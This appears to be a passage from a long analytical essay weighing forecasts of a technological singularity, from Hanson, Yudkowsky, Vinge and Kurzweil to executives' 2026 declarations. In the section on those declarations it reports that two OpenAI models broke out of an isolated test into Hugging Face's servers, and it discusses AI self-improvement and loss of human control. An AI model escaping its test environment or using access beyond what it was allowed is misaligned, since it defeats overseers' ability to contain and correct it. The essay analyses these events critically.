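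Hanson's forecast of very fast growth also makes his forecast of shared growth harder to defend. In an economy that doubles every 15 years, a firm that starts growing three months before its rivals gains a lead of about 1 per cent. In one that doubles every month, the same head start makes the firm eight times as large as its rivals. For Hanson's world to stay reasonably equal, advances would have to spread between firms within days or weeks, much faster than the methods of the Industrial Revolution spread from Britain.

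### What Hanson has written since language models

AI has since advanced without emulations. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written while the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, Hanson put his median date for human-level AI at about 2150. He was "pretty sure" it would not come within thirty years and offered to bet on it. He wrote that impressive demonstrations had appeared every decade since 1950, and that one had persuaded him in 1983 to leave graduate school for nine years of AI research. He still thought emulations were "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human level first.

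Past disappointments are a fair reason for doubt, but they are weak evidence of how far current methods can go. Hanson also proposed a better test, which is to track AI's share of income. Far more income goes to human workers than to machines, more to machines than to computers, and more to computers than to AI. He would start to worry about AI displacing people once its share became high, and at the time he saw it rising only very slowly. AI companies' revenues have grown very fast since then, though they are still tiny compared with the world's wage bill. The test might give little warning, because in Hanson's own picture of the rising sea, most of the change comes at once when the water reaches the plateau.

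He remained confident about what would follow. He argued that a typical factory takes only a few months to produce goods worth what the factory cost. Factories that could also supply their own workers, and everything else they need, could therefore double the economy every few months. In his earlier model, the speed came mostly from falling computer prices. This argument counts a factory's whole output, although part of that value comes from parts and materials that other firms supplied. It also leaves out much of the economy's other buildings and equipment, which in a rich country are usually worth several years of total output. A machine economy might need fewer houses and shops, but it would still need power stations, mines and roads.

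*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later summary in which Hanson expected the change to begin in the next few centuries and to take about a decade. More recently, he has argued that AI is not essential to the main result. Over the past thousand years, people have become much better at increasing their wealth but hardly any better at increasing their numbers, so each person has become richer. He expects wages to fall back to subsistence once someone finds a way to make workers as fast as wealth. On this view, the main effect of AI might be to make that happen sooner.

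Hanson's early work still has some influence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites his history of growth and his argument about machine labour among the reasons to think explosive growth is plausible. It also notes that researchers disagree widely about the next few decades.

Recent progress fits neither man's account well. Hanson seems to have been wrong about the route. Nobody has emulated a human brain, while language models already do many tasks that he expected emulations to do. In 2008 he also thought that a project like Cyc, whose staff typed in millions of common-sense facts by hand, might one day contain enough knowledge to read everything people had written. Language models needed no such preparation. Yudkowsky was closer in expecting a general method to matter more than hand-entered knowledge. But he had criticised the hope of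 building a mind without understanding how it works, and the companies that make language models have made much progress without that understanding.

The evidence so far favours Hanson on how advances spread. Several companies in America and China have systems of broadly similar ability, and rivals have often matched an important advance within months. These systems also depend on specialised chips, enormous data centres and text written by millions of people, so they are products of a whole economy rather than one isolated project. Yudkowsky's argument, however, was about an AI that can improve itself with little human help. Developers already use AI to help build its successors, but people still direct the work, so his forecast hasn't been fully tested.

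Language models also change Hanson's picture of the plateau. They share with emulations the feature that mattered most to him, since a company can train one model and run many copies at once. But their abilities are much more uneven than a person's. They can write a competent legal summary in seconds and still make mistakes that no lawyer would, and they can't repair a roof. If they keep improving, they will probably take over some tasks early and leave closely related ones to people for years. The remaining work would become more valuable in the meantime, and the speed-up would come more gradually than with emulations.

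## The case that no singularity will come

The best-known critics of the singularity allow that machines may one day be as intelligent as people. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016), an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and doubted only that such machines would then improve themselves exponentially fast. David Thorstad also grants, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, that AI may approach human intelligence, but he attacks the assumption that its growth would then speed up and keep going. Both argue against Good's intelligence explosion. Hanson's forecast needs only machines cheap and capable enough to replace workers, so it escapes some of their objections.

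### Speed and self-improvement

Enthusiasts often point out that electronic circuits run far faster than neurons. Walsh answers that speed is not the same as intelligence. He adapts Vinge's example of a dog's mind running at high speed, and says that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess.

Yampolskiy had made nearly all of Walsh's arguments a year earlier, but in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) he leans towards expecting a singularity. He replies that nobody has tried speeding up a dog, and that an Intel 286, a processor from the 1980s, is too slow to transcribe live speech but could do it if it ran faster. The comparison is poor, because a chip can run any program and a dog can learn only some skills. It fits people better, since they already have general abilities. A machine that thought like a good engineer but a thousand times as fast would do a thousand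 years of thinking in one. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Bostrom's view that the factor could be as high as a million. Walsh's argument therefore works well against the idea that faster chips alone will produce a human-level machine, but it gives little reason to doubt what might happen once such a machine exists.

Walsh also sees nothing special about human intelligence, which he places on a spectrum from cockroaches through mice to people. Enthusiasts who treat human intelligence as a tipping point do not say whether a machine has to surpass an average person or the cleverest one who ever lived. Yampolskiy replies that human intelligence is equivalent to a universal computer, because a person with unlimited time and paper can calculate anything that a computer can. But ordinary computers have been universal in this sense for decades without causing an intelligence explosion.

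A better reply is that the threshold depends on who does AI research. People still direct nearly all of it, so a machine good enough to replace them would complete the loop in Good's argument, however its intelligence ranked against that of animals. Walsh objects that this assumes people are clever enough to build such a machine. But he expects them to build a superhuman one, so his remaining doubt is whether it could improve itself.

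Walsh argues that being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it, and he considers this one of the strongest objections. By 2016 neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but that skill had not helped to improve the networks themselves, and people had worked out every advance in the learning methods. The Intrinsic Perspective's *superintelligence is a free lunch* quotes a similar argument from the writer Ted Chiang, who points out that nobody with an IQ of 160 has raised someone else's from 70 to 100. Chiang's comparison has the same weakness as More's point about cognitive scientists, since brains are much harder to edit than software. Yampolskiy replies to Walsh that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at AI research, but he still calls Walsh's objection probably the strongest.

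Walsh's evidence is now out of date, because language models, unlike speech recognisers, can write software, and their makers use them to build the next ones. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote over 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026. The figure is the company's own, and writing code is only part of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

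### Diminishing returns, bottlenecks and limits

Walsh also raises McDermott's objection to Chalmers, that each gain may be smaller than the last and the total may have a ceiling. Yampolskiy replies with the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, whose terms shrink towards zero although their sum grows without limit. His mathematics is right, but the sum grows so slowly that it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10. A machine that made one such improvement a day would need almost 34 years to get that far. Shrinking gains can therefore rule out an explosion even if the total has no ceiling.

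The same can happen if better minds are harder to design. Suppose the work of designing a mind is proportional to the square of its intelligence, and a team builds a machine twice as intelligent as itself. The machine works twice as fast as the team, but in the time the team took, it can design a successor only 1.4 times as intelligent as itself. Later gains are smaller still, and no machine reaches four times the team's intelligence. If each machine can build on the previous design and do only the extra work, progress never stops, but intelligence rises by a similar amount each time.

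Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond. Anglers catch the easiest fish first, leaving those that are warier and live deeper, and a better angler cannot change which fish are left. New drugs approved per billion dollars of research, for instance, fell from over forty in the 1950s to under one in the 2000s. He adds that even a small loss of productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement. But the machine's gains build up over the same rounds, so, as in the earlier table of redesigns, rising difficulty prevents an explosion only if it grows as fast as the designers' ability.

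Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest cannot, the whole process can never become more than ten times as fast. Doing the nine-tenths a hundred times as fast makes the whole process 9.2 times as fast, which leaves little more to gain there. For self-improving machines, the slow part might be mining materials, building chip factories or generating power. An enthusiast can reply that engineers look for ways round whatever delays them most, so the slow part may shrink. That reply is fair over several years but weak over the minutes, hours or days of what Bostrom calls a fast takeoff.

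Walsh adds that some limits apply to any machine. If a puzzle with n pieces takes 2ⁿ steps to solve, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more pieces. There are also problems that no computer can solve. Yampolskiy answers that a machine does not have to solve impossible problems to surpass people, who cannot solve them either. The limits count only against claims of unlimited ability. Researchers have solved draughts, for example, so no machine, however intelligent, could play it better than an existing program.

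### Whether better hardware means more intelligence

The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times as intelligent as they were in 1972. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponentially more computing power brought only linear improvement. If this holds generally, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

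For chess and Go, the result depends on the scale. Both games use Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one and an 800-point lead means about a hundred to one. Linear gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in the odds of beating a given opponent. Walsh had noticed the general problem that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

In 2024 Thorstad wrote that nobody had offered a plausible measure on which AI's performance improved exponentially. There is now a candidate from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), this length rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5 in 2025, and had doubled about every three months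 since 2024. METR later cut its figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, which hardly changes the trend. But Epoch AI, in a September 2026 analysis of its index of AI capabilities, found that the best score had risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, so the same progress can look exponential on one measure and linear on another.

The choice of units also affects Thorstad's reply to Bostrom, who described an intelligence explosion with a simple formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

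rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort spent improving the machine. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to add one unit of intelligence. Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, and that the machine supplies more and more of the effort. Growth then becomes hyperbolic. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

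Bostrom based the falling recalcitrance on Moore's law, assuming that research effort had stayed roughly constant. Thorstad objects that each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971, and concludes that recalcitrance was rising. But a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, so each extra transistor took far less effort. If intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors, Bostrom's growth would still be hyperbolic, with k at about 1.8 instead of 2 in the equation dx/dt = x^k. If intelligence rises only with the logarithm of that number, there is no explosion. Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends much more on intelligence rising slowly with hardware than on the growing research effort needed to sustain Moore's law.

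Thorstad is more convincing when he says that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis with the example of Turing, whose ability was supposedly only a little above average but who designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, and that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design such machines. Chalmers needs the gains to continue for only a few dozen generations, but one example is not enough to show that they would last even that long.

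### Allen's complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves challenged Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces passages from their article and from Kurzweil's reply. Allen and Greaves accepted that a singularity might happen one day, but they thought it would require much better software as well as faster hardware. They also thought nobody could write such software without first understanding human thought. They expected a "complexity brake" to slow progress towards that understanding, because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further.

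They also wrote that Kurzweil's laws would "work until they don't". Kurzweil replied that this is true of a single paradigm but not of the whole succession. He compared his law to thermodynamics, where nobody can predict the path of one molecule but a gas as a whole behaves very predictably. The comparison gives his argument little support, because physicists have tested the gas laws on countless samples and there is only one history of technology.

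Kurzweil made a better point about the brain. It has around 100 trillion connections, but he puts the design information in the genome at only tens of millions of bytes, which means much of the brain must consist of repeated patterns. That limits how much there is to discover, but discovering it could still be hard. People have studied Go for more than two thousand years, even though its rules fit on a page.

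AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* divides the argument into three ways of getting the software a singularity would need: understanding the brain, copying it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought none of them would succeed by 2045, but AI Impacts notes that he offered too little evidence about the rate of progress to settle whether he was right. Building from scratch has since gone much faster than he expected. Language models do a wide range of intellectual work although their makers never worked out how people think, so a lot of capable software did not need the understanding Allen thought essential. The same methods may still not be enough for a singularity.

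Allen's doubts about copying the brain have held up better, and they apply directly to Hanson's view that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. Cannon (2011) argues for the same view in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*. Allen and Greaves's article, which Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* discusses, says that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how the parts work together. In 1986, biologists published a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, but nobody has yet produced a simulation that does everything the worm does.

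### Intelligence without a single scale

Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, calls it a misconception that intelligence has a single dimension. People picture it like loudness, rising from a small animal to a genius, and imagine turning it up further. He concludes on The Technium that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

Current AI supports his premise. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes AI as likely to combine superhuman ability in some areas with surprising errors in others, and argues that no single number can measure general intelligence without arbitrary choices. But Kelly's conclusion does not follow. Someone who beats you in all ten events of a decathlon is the better athlete however the judges weight the events. Similarly, a machine that beat the best people at every intellectual task would be more intelligent than people in the sense Good intended.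 An intelligence explosion might require less, since the machine only has to be better at designing machines. Kelly's premise does make it unlikely that AI will overtake people at a single moment, because AI will probably pass them at different tasks in different years.

The AI researcher François Chollet goes further and denies that general intelligence exists. In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello quotes his view that our environment, not our brain, currently limits our intelligence. If so, a machine that improved only its own mind would soon gain little. This objection is stronger than Kelly's. But it resembles More's point about slow experiments and shares its weakness, since much AI research takes place inside a computer.

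Chollet also devised a set of puzzles called ARC, which Thorstad suggests as one possible way to measure machine intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a version that people can solve completely but on which the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent. Six months later, in September 2026, the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent on its standard test. The test cannot reveal an intelligence explosion because scores stop at 100, but the gain shows that a low score on a new kind of problem is poor evidence that AI will stay bad at it.

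### The comparison with religion

Some critics suspect that people believe in the singularity because they want to. On The Technium, Kelly calls the expectation of a superhuman AI takeover "akin to a religious belief". The novelist David Brin speaks of "techno-transcendentalism", and *i robot* quotes the biologist P. Z. Myers, who dismisses Kurzweil's theories as New Age spiritualism.

The resemblance is real. Kurzweil forecasts the defeat of ageing and death, and he has a personal reason to hope for it. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, his father died of a heart attack at 57, and Kurzweil is certain that his father will be back soon. He told Rolling Stone that a person is a software program without a backup.

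A wish like this can help explain why someone finds the idea attractive and accepts weak evidence for it. It is also a guide to where mistakes are likely. Kurzweil's hopes could have had little effect on the price of computers, which anyone can check, but they could have influenced his choice of the threshold that gave him 2045. That does not prove he chose wrongly. People who longed to fly had a motive to believe in aeroplanes, and some of them succeeded in building one. Sceptics can have motives too, since it is comforting to think that nothing will ever surpass us.

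The comparison also fits some versions much better than others. Walsh regrets that the singularity's links with life extension and transhumanism have distracted people from whether machines will improve themselves exponentially. Eden (2016) makes a similar distinction in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, where he denies that "pulp" singularities are scientific hypotheses. Few people would hope for Hanson's future, in which trillions of workers earn subsistence wages.

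### Which objections Hanson escapes

Some objections apply only to infinite growth. In *Appendix L*, Bess takes Kurzweil's figures literally, so that the pace of progress doubles in fourteen years, then in seven more, and so on. These intervals add up to 28 years, so progress that started doubling this way in 2000 would become infinitely fast in 2028. That is absurd, but Kurzweil says growth rates will stay finite, and Hanson expects physical limits to end fast growth. Other objections concern speed or dates, and only a few would apply to any large speed-up.

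| Objection | What it mainly counts against | Does Hanson escape it? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed is not intelligence | Getting human-level AI from faster chips alone | Yes, since emulations would start with human abilities |
| Doing a task is not self-improvement | Good's explosion | Yes |
| Ideas get harder to find | The speed of any growth that depends on research | No |
| Bottlenecks | Any very fast growth | No |
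| The complexity brake | Kurzweil's date | Not if he relies on emulations |
| Intelligence has no single scale | One moment when AI overtakes people | Mostly, though uneven abilities would make the change slower |
| Physical limits | Endless or infinite growth | Yes |

Hanson shares the sceptics' doubts about Good's explosion, at least when it happens inside one small project. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces his fifteen reasons for doubting it and his remark that the story sounds like a comic-book plot. He argued that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses and that new designs for AI systems had become increasingly rare. In 2017, a year after his book appeared, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. He had underestimated how much a new design could matter, but the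 transformer spread quickly to other companies, as his view of innovation would suggest.

Thorstad says that some weaker economic claims are separate from the hypothesis he attacks and deserve serious consideration, though he calls them highly contentious. But his point about bottlenecks may be a bigger problem for Hanson than for Good. Software can improve inside a computer, whereas the world economy could hardly double every week or two without new mines, factories and power stations. Machine workers would build these faster, but ordinary concrete would still take about four weeks to reach its design strength.

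Thorstad's doubts about hardware also affect Hanson's economic model of machine labour, which depends on falling computer prices for nearly all of its speed-up. Thorstad reports that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade, and that most of the others think it already has. Computer prices could keep falling for other reasons, though.

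## Whether the definitions name one testable claim

Many of the sceptics' objections count against one version of the singularity but not others. People may be describing different aspects of one event, or they may be making separate predictions that share a name. If the predictions are separate, evidence for one may not support the others, and anyone who announces that the singularity has arrived needs to say which version they mean.

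### Attempts to sort the meanings

In his 1998 comments on Vinge, Bostrom counted at least three things that writers called the singularity:

- Verticality: technology develops extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: someone creates an artificial mind greater than any human one.
- Unpredictability: nobody can foresee anything beyond a certain date, except perhaps what follows from physics.

Bostrom thought Vinge believed that technology would take off, that superintelligence would arrive, and that people could not predict what came next, but he couldn't tell which of these claims belonged to Vinge's definition. If the first two came true but people could still predict what came next, Vinge could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and he had misjudged its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people did not talk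 past one another.

The novelist Damien Broderick reported in the same discussion that Sandberg also had three varieties in 1998, but not the same three. One was the "Transcension", in which people turn into something completely different and unknowable. Another was the prediction horizon, which is Bostrom's unpredictability. The third was the inflexion point, where the S-curve of progress is steepest and starts to slow. This is almost the reverse of what most people mean by a singularity, because acceleration ends there.

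Sandberg's list had grown to nine definitions by his 2010 paper, "An Overview of Models of Technological Singularity". It kept the horizon and the inflexion point and added accelerating change, self-improving technology, the intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, a shift to a new form of organisation, a crisis caused by too much complexity, and infinite progress. He thought few people, if any, found the last one plausible. Hanson's jump between growth rates fits best under the shift to a new form of organisation, though not very well, because Hanson defines the jump by how fast output grows.

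Yudkowsky's "Three Major Singularity Schools" (2007) is more useful for testing because he separated a modest claim from a strong one in each school. He associated the schools with Kurzweil, Vinge and Good.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change will be faster than in the past | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict when inventions will arrive |
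| Event horizon | Minds greater than ours will make the future far stranger than new gadgets could | Only an equally clever mind could predict them, so nobody can foresee what follows |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds that can improve minds create a feedback loop | The loop runs away at the speed of electronics and soon produces superintelligence |

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another.

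### Which claims can be true together

Kurzweil's dates show the conflict. In his fitted formula, the computing power that $1,000 buys rises about two-million-fold between 2029 and 2045, while the doubling time falls smoothly. The curve doesn't change course in 2029, although he expects machines to match people that year. If Vinge's strict claim is right, nobody today could forecast the price of computing in 2045, because minds greater than ours would probably be setting it by then. If Good's argument is right, machines would start designing the chips soon after 2029, so the curve should bend sharply upward and the threshold should come well before 2045.

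A weaker form of Vinge's claim avoids the conflict. Under it, a forecaster could use a smooth curve to date the arrival of superhuman minds but couldn't predict what happens afterward. Kurzweil, however, makes predictions about that later period too.

Several of the other claims are independent. Verticality and superintelligence could each occur without the other, since Hanson's brain emulations would speed up growth without being smarter than people, and the first superhuman machine might need twenty years to design a better one. Good's intelligence explosion does imply superintelligence, but people could also build a superintelligence step by step, without an explosion.

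In 1998, Bostrom considered what would happen if people developed superintelligence or advanced nanotechnology, but not both. With only nanotechnology that could assemble almost anything from molecules, he expected very fast progress but no singularity, because people would still need years to design complex machines. With only superintelligence, he thought there might still be a singularity, though nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer within days. So although he listed verticality and superintelligence separately, he treated superintelligence as more important.

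### One event or one author's concept

Hanson had hoped to avoid this confusion by asking only about Vinge's version. He gave up on 16 September 1998, after Vinge had reduced his position to two mild points. In the posts that Finney and colleagues exchanged, Hanson concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson wrote that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast this would happen, but that they were not part of the concept and Vinge would not elaborate on or defend them.

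Vinge's own list of outcomes supports the complaint, because it includes a case in which the singularity "doesn't happen (or is not recognizable)". If a singularity could happen unrecognised, failing to see one would not count against the claim.

Yudkowsky thought Hanson had asked the wrong question. He considered Vinge's view correct but too abstract to check for flaws, and wanted to debate a more specific model. He reminded Hanson that the original question had been whether the concept of a singularity was flawed. Hanson answered that he had asked about Vinge's concept to avoid "this elephant that becomes all things to all people".

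A week later, Yudkowsky replied with a parody of the Bible. The Singularity makes itself known to several people, including a mathematician, who says that it breaks our models, and an economist, who says that it will be rapid but knowable, like other revolutions. Each describes it in the terms of his own field, "but the whole truth was known to none". The parody implies that the Singularity is an event that is real or not, regardless of what any one author means by the word.

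Historians disagree about what the Industrial Revolution essentially was, but they are still discussing the same thing because they can point to Britain around 1800. A future event can be identified only by its description, so if two descriptions could come true in different centuries, or one without the other, they do not describe the same event. Yudkowsky's 2007 position, with its contradictory strong claims, is hard to reconcile with his 1998 parody.

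### What would count for and against each definition

The table takes the main versions separately. The tests follow from each definition, although in most cases its author never stated them.

| Definition | What would confirm it | What would refute it | Can it be dated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman minds (Vinge's mild claim) | A system beats the best people at every intellectual task, and experts can no longer follow its advances | Such a system exists, but people understand its advances as well as earlier ones | Roughly |
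| Prediction horizon (Vinge's strict claim) | Earlier forecasts about the world after superhuman minds do no better than guesses | Some of those forecasts reliably beat guessing | Only afterwards |
| Intelligence explosion (Good) | AI designs its successors unaided, and large gains come faster and faster | AI does all the research, but the gains shrink or slow down | Roughly, from when people stop doing the work |
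| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Computing keeps to his curve until 2045 | Doubling times stop shrinking | Yes, in advance |
| Jump in growth (Hanson) | World product doubles every few weeks or months | No such jump by about 2100 | Afterwards, to within a few years |
| Inflexion point (Sandberg's lists) | Progress peaks, then slows for decades | Progress keeps accelerating | Only long afterwards |
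| Infinite progress | Nothing could | The date passes | To the day |

Two of the refutations depend on a deadline. If Hanson had said only that growth would jump one day, no amount of slow growth could have proved him wrong. The tests of Vinge's and Good's claims have a different weakness. Nobody can apply them until the machines exist, so nobody can yet check whether machine researchers would lead to an intelligence explosion.

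Vinge's mild claim also needs a measure of how well people understand an advance, and nobody has supplied one. Hanson's claim is the easiest to test because statistical offices already publish estimates of output, but it is also the furthest from what most people now mean by "singularity".

### The declarations of 2026

Several heads of technology companies have announced the singularity, or something close to it, this year. Reports differ on when they said it and sometimes on their wording.

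Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, was the earliest. According to Ziua News' *Elon Musk spune că "singularitatea" AI este deja atinsă*, published on 6 January 2026, David Holz, founder of the image-generator company Midjourney, wrote on X that AI had greatly increased his productivity. Musk replied that the singularity had arrived. He later suggested that 2026 might be the year it happened, in reply to a researcher impressed by AI coding tools. Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock* quotes the later post as "2026 is the year of Singularity".

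In May Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam's *AI singularity explained* dates the remark to 20 May and says Hassabis also described current AI agents as a dress rehearsal. It counts Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia among those who declared a singularity too, but the March remark it cites was that artificial general intelligence, usually meaning a machine with broadly human abilities, had effectively been achieved. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Huang dismisses talk of the singularity as "made up".

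The July declarations followed a security breach. Hoque's *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins* recounts that on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" the next day. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "We are now, like, in the singularity" on the *Relentless* podcast. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) dates his remark to 25 July, a Saturday, and ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) also says the episode came out on a Saturday.

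Musk's July post therefore came three days before the podcast. Shivam writes that Musk endorsed Altman's framing, and The Week dates Musk's post a few weeks before Altman's remark, but neither account fits the post's date. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes that Musk was responding to someone else's post about recent advances in AI, including the breach.

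Altman did not define "singularity" in the passages that news outlets quoted, so reporters supplied four different definitions, each of which turns his statement into a different claim. ABC News defines it as the point at which AI can improve itself. The Week defines it as the point at which people can no longer keep up with that improvement, and Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* defines it as the point at which they can no longer predict the technology's progress. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes to Kurzweil the idea of an unmistakable break after which progress becomes unpredictable, which is much closer to Vinge's view than to Kurzweil's smooth curve.

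### "The Gentle Singularity"

Altman had written more carefully in a June 2025 blog post, "The Gentle Singularity". He wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". But he also wrote, as Fortune (2025) reported, that humanity was only "close to building digital superintelligence", and that things were so far much less weird than it seemed they should be. He called the help AI gave researchers a "larval version" of self-improvement, but said this was not the same as a system updating its own code completely autonomously.

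The post also contained testable predictions. Altman expected that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can work out novel insights, and that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reports the robot prediction as saying that such robots will be commonplace by 2027. The prediction about novel insights has held up well. In July an Anthropic model helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for decades.

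By "event horizon," Altman seems to have meant a point of no return. He did not mean Vinge's wall, since his post went on to make forecasts for the years beyond the horizon. Bostrom used the same image in July, in comments to Business Insider that The Week quotes. He said people might enter the singularity the way a person falls into a large black hole, crossing the horizon without noticing anything but never able to get back.

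If Bostrom is right, the ordinary look of daily life is not evidence for or against Altman's claim. An astronaut who knew a black hole's mass could calculate where its horizon lay, but nobody has an equation for AI's point of no return. The only direct test would be to try to stop, and OpenAI was able to shut down the models that had attacked Hugging Face.

### The replies

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the psychologist Gary Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the term, and that hardly anyone had asked them to. He then tried several definitions himself and found that none had been met. People can still switch AI off, they have not merged with it through brain implants, and they can still predict some of the future. He also pointed to employers who had boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hired people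 again.

Marcus tested Good's version with ten tasks from a bet he had made with the AI researcher Miles Brundage, including writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. By his count, current AI could do two at most. The test is fair to Good's definition, which requires a machine to far surpass everyone at everything. But no single person could do all ten tasks, so a machine could fail and still be as capable as most people. Marcus is a long-standing critic of the AI industry and did the scoring himself, though a more generous judge would probably not have counted all ten either.

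Shivam reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Business Insider he did not think Altman himself believed the threshold had been met. Russell cited Altman's June forecast that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. That date is twenty months after the podcast, and even then people would still be doing the rest of the research.

Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of self-improvement, because current systems do not keep learning after their training. He compared working with one to having a brilliant recruit who is always on "their first day at the job". This limits what the systems can do, but it may not prevent Good's loop, since a machine that never learned anything new could still design a better successor.

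Even Yampolskiy answered that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". In Shivam's account, only James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, agreed with Altman. He took the breach as evidence that humans had already lost control of AI.

### Which definitions the facts meet

No definition in the table includes control. Software can escape its makers' control without being intelligent, as the Morris worm did in 1988, when it spread across the early internet much faster than the student who wrote it had intended. A superintelligence might also stay obedient, as Good hoped. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, and that the models in the breach were still pursuing a task people had given them. His point about the breach is reasonable, but his requirements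 add another definition of the singularity.

The other facts behind the declarations are relevant to the claims in the table. The results in mathematics show that AI can now equal or beat the best people at some intellectual tasks, though Vinge's claim requires it to do so at all of them. Vinge's strict claim cannot be tested yet, and Altman's forecast for 2028 shows that Altman, at least, does not think the future has become unpredictable. AI is doing a growing share of the work at the companies that make it, which brings Good's version closer than the others, but people still direct the research.

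Kurzweil's date is nineteen years away, and computing power per dollar has fallen behind the curve he projected. Hanson's version concerns economic growth, and the world economy is still growing by only about 3 per cent a year. At that rate it doubles in about 23 years. Progress has not become infinite, and nobody can yet say whether it has passed an inflexion point.

So the facts fit none of these definitions, but they do fit the much looser claim that a gradual transformation has begun. Altman probably meant this, since he told the podcast that AI had followed an exponential curve with no single tipping point. But that claim has no natural starting date. In 1998, in one of the posts by Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan argued that the singularity had happened or was under way. He counted large firms, which depend on language, money, writing and law, as superhuman intelligences because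 companies design aircraft that no one person fully understands. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that the feeling of having reached a critical moment is poor evidence of one, because an exponential curve gives that impression at every point.

People now use the word even more loosely. In November Fortune published a package called "Welcome to the Singularity", in which six executives and thinkers discussed whether AI can be good, whether people should merge with it and whether it will become conscious. None of the printed quotations defines a singularity. *Welcome to the Singularity*, an internet forum post by srmanuel (2026), reports that Musk used the phrase on 22 November for a claimed 25-fold gain in the safety of Tesla's self-driving software. It also quotes him as announcing that "unequivocal super intelligence" had arrived, and *Elon Musk*,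 a blog post by Mark (2026), gives the same words. Neither source is strong, but if the quotations are accurate, Musk has now announced the singularity in January, July and November of the same year.

Hassabis's "foothills" is the most defensible of the declarations, as Marcus conceded, because it implies that the singularity has not happened yet. It is still a prediction that the singularity will come, and Hassabis gave no date by which to expect it.

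## Whether automated research would make growth explode

If machines take over research, each advance can supply more researchers, and progress might keep speeding up. But the easiest discoveries come first, so each advance also makes the next one harder. Economists have an equation for comparing these two effects and rough estimates of its inputs.

### The idea equation

A common version of the equation is

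growth rate of technology = c × R^λ / A^φ

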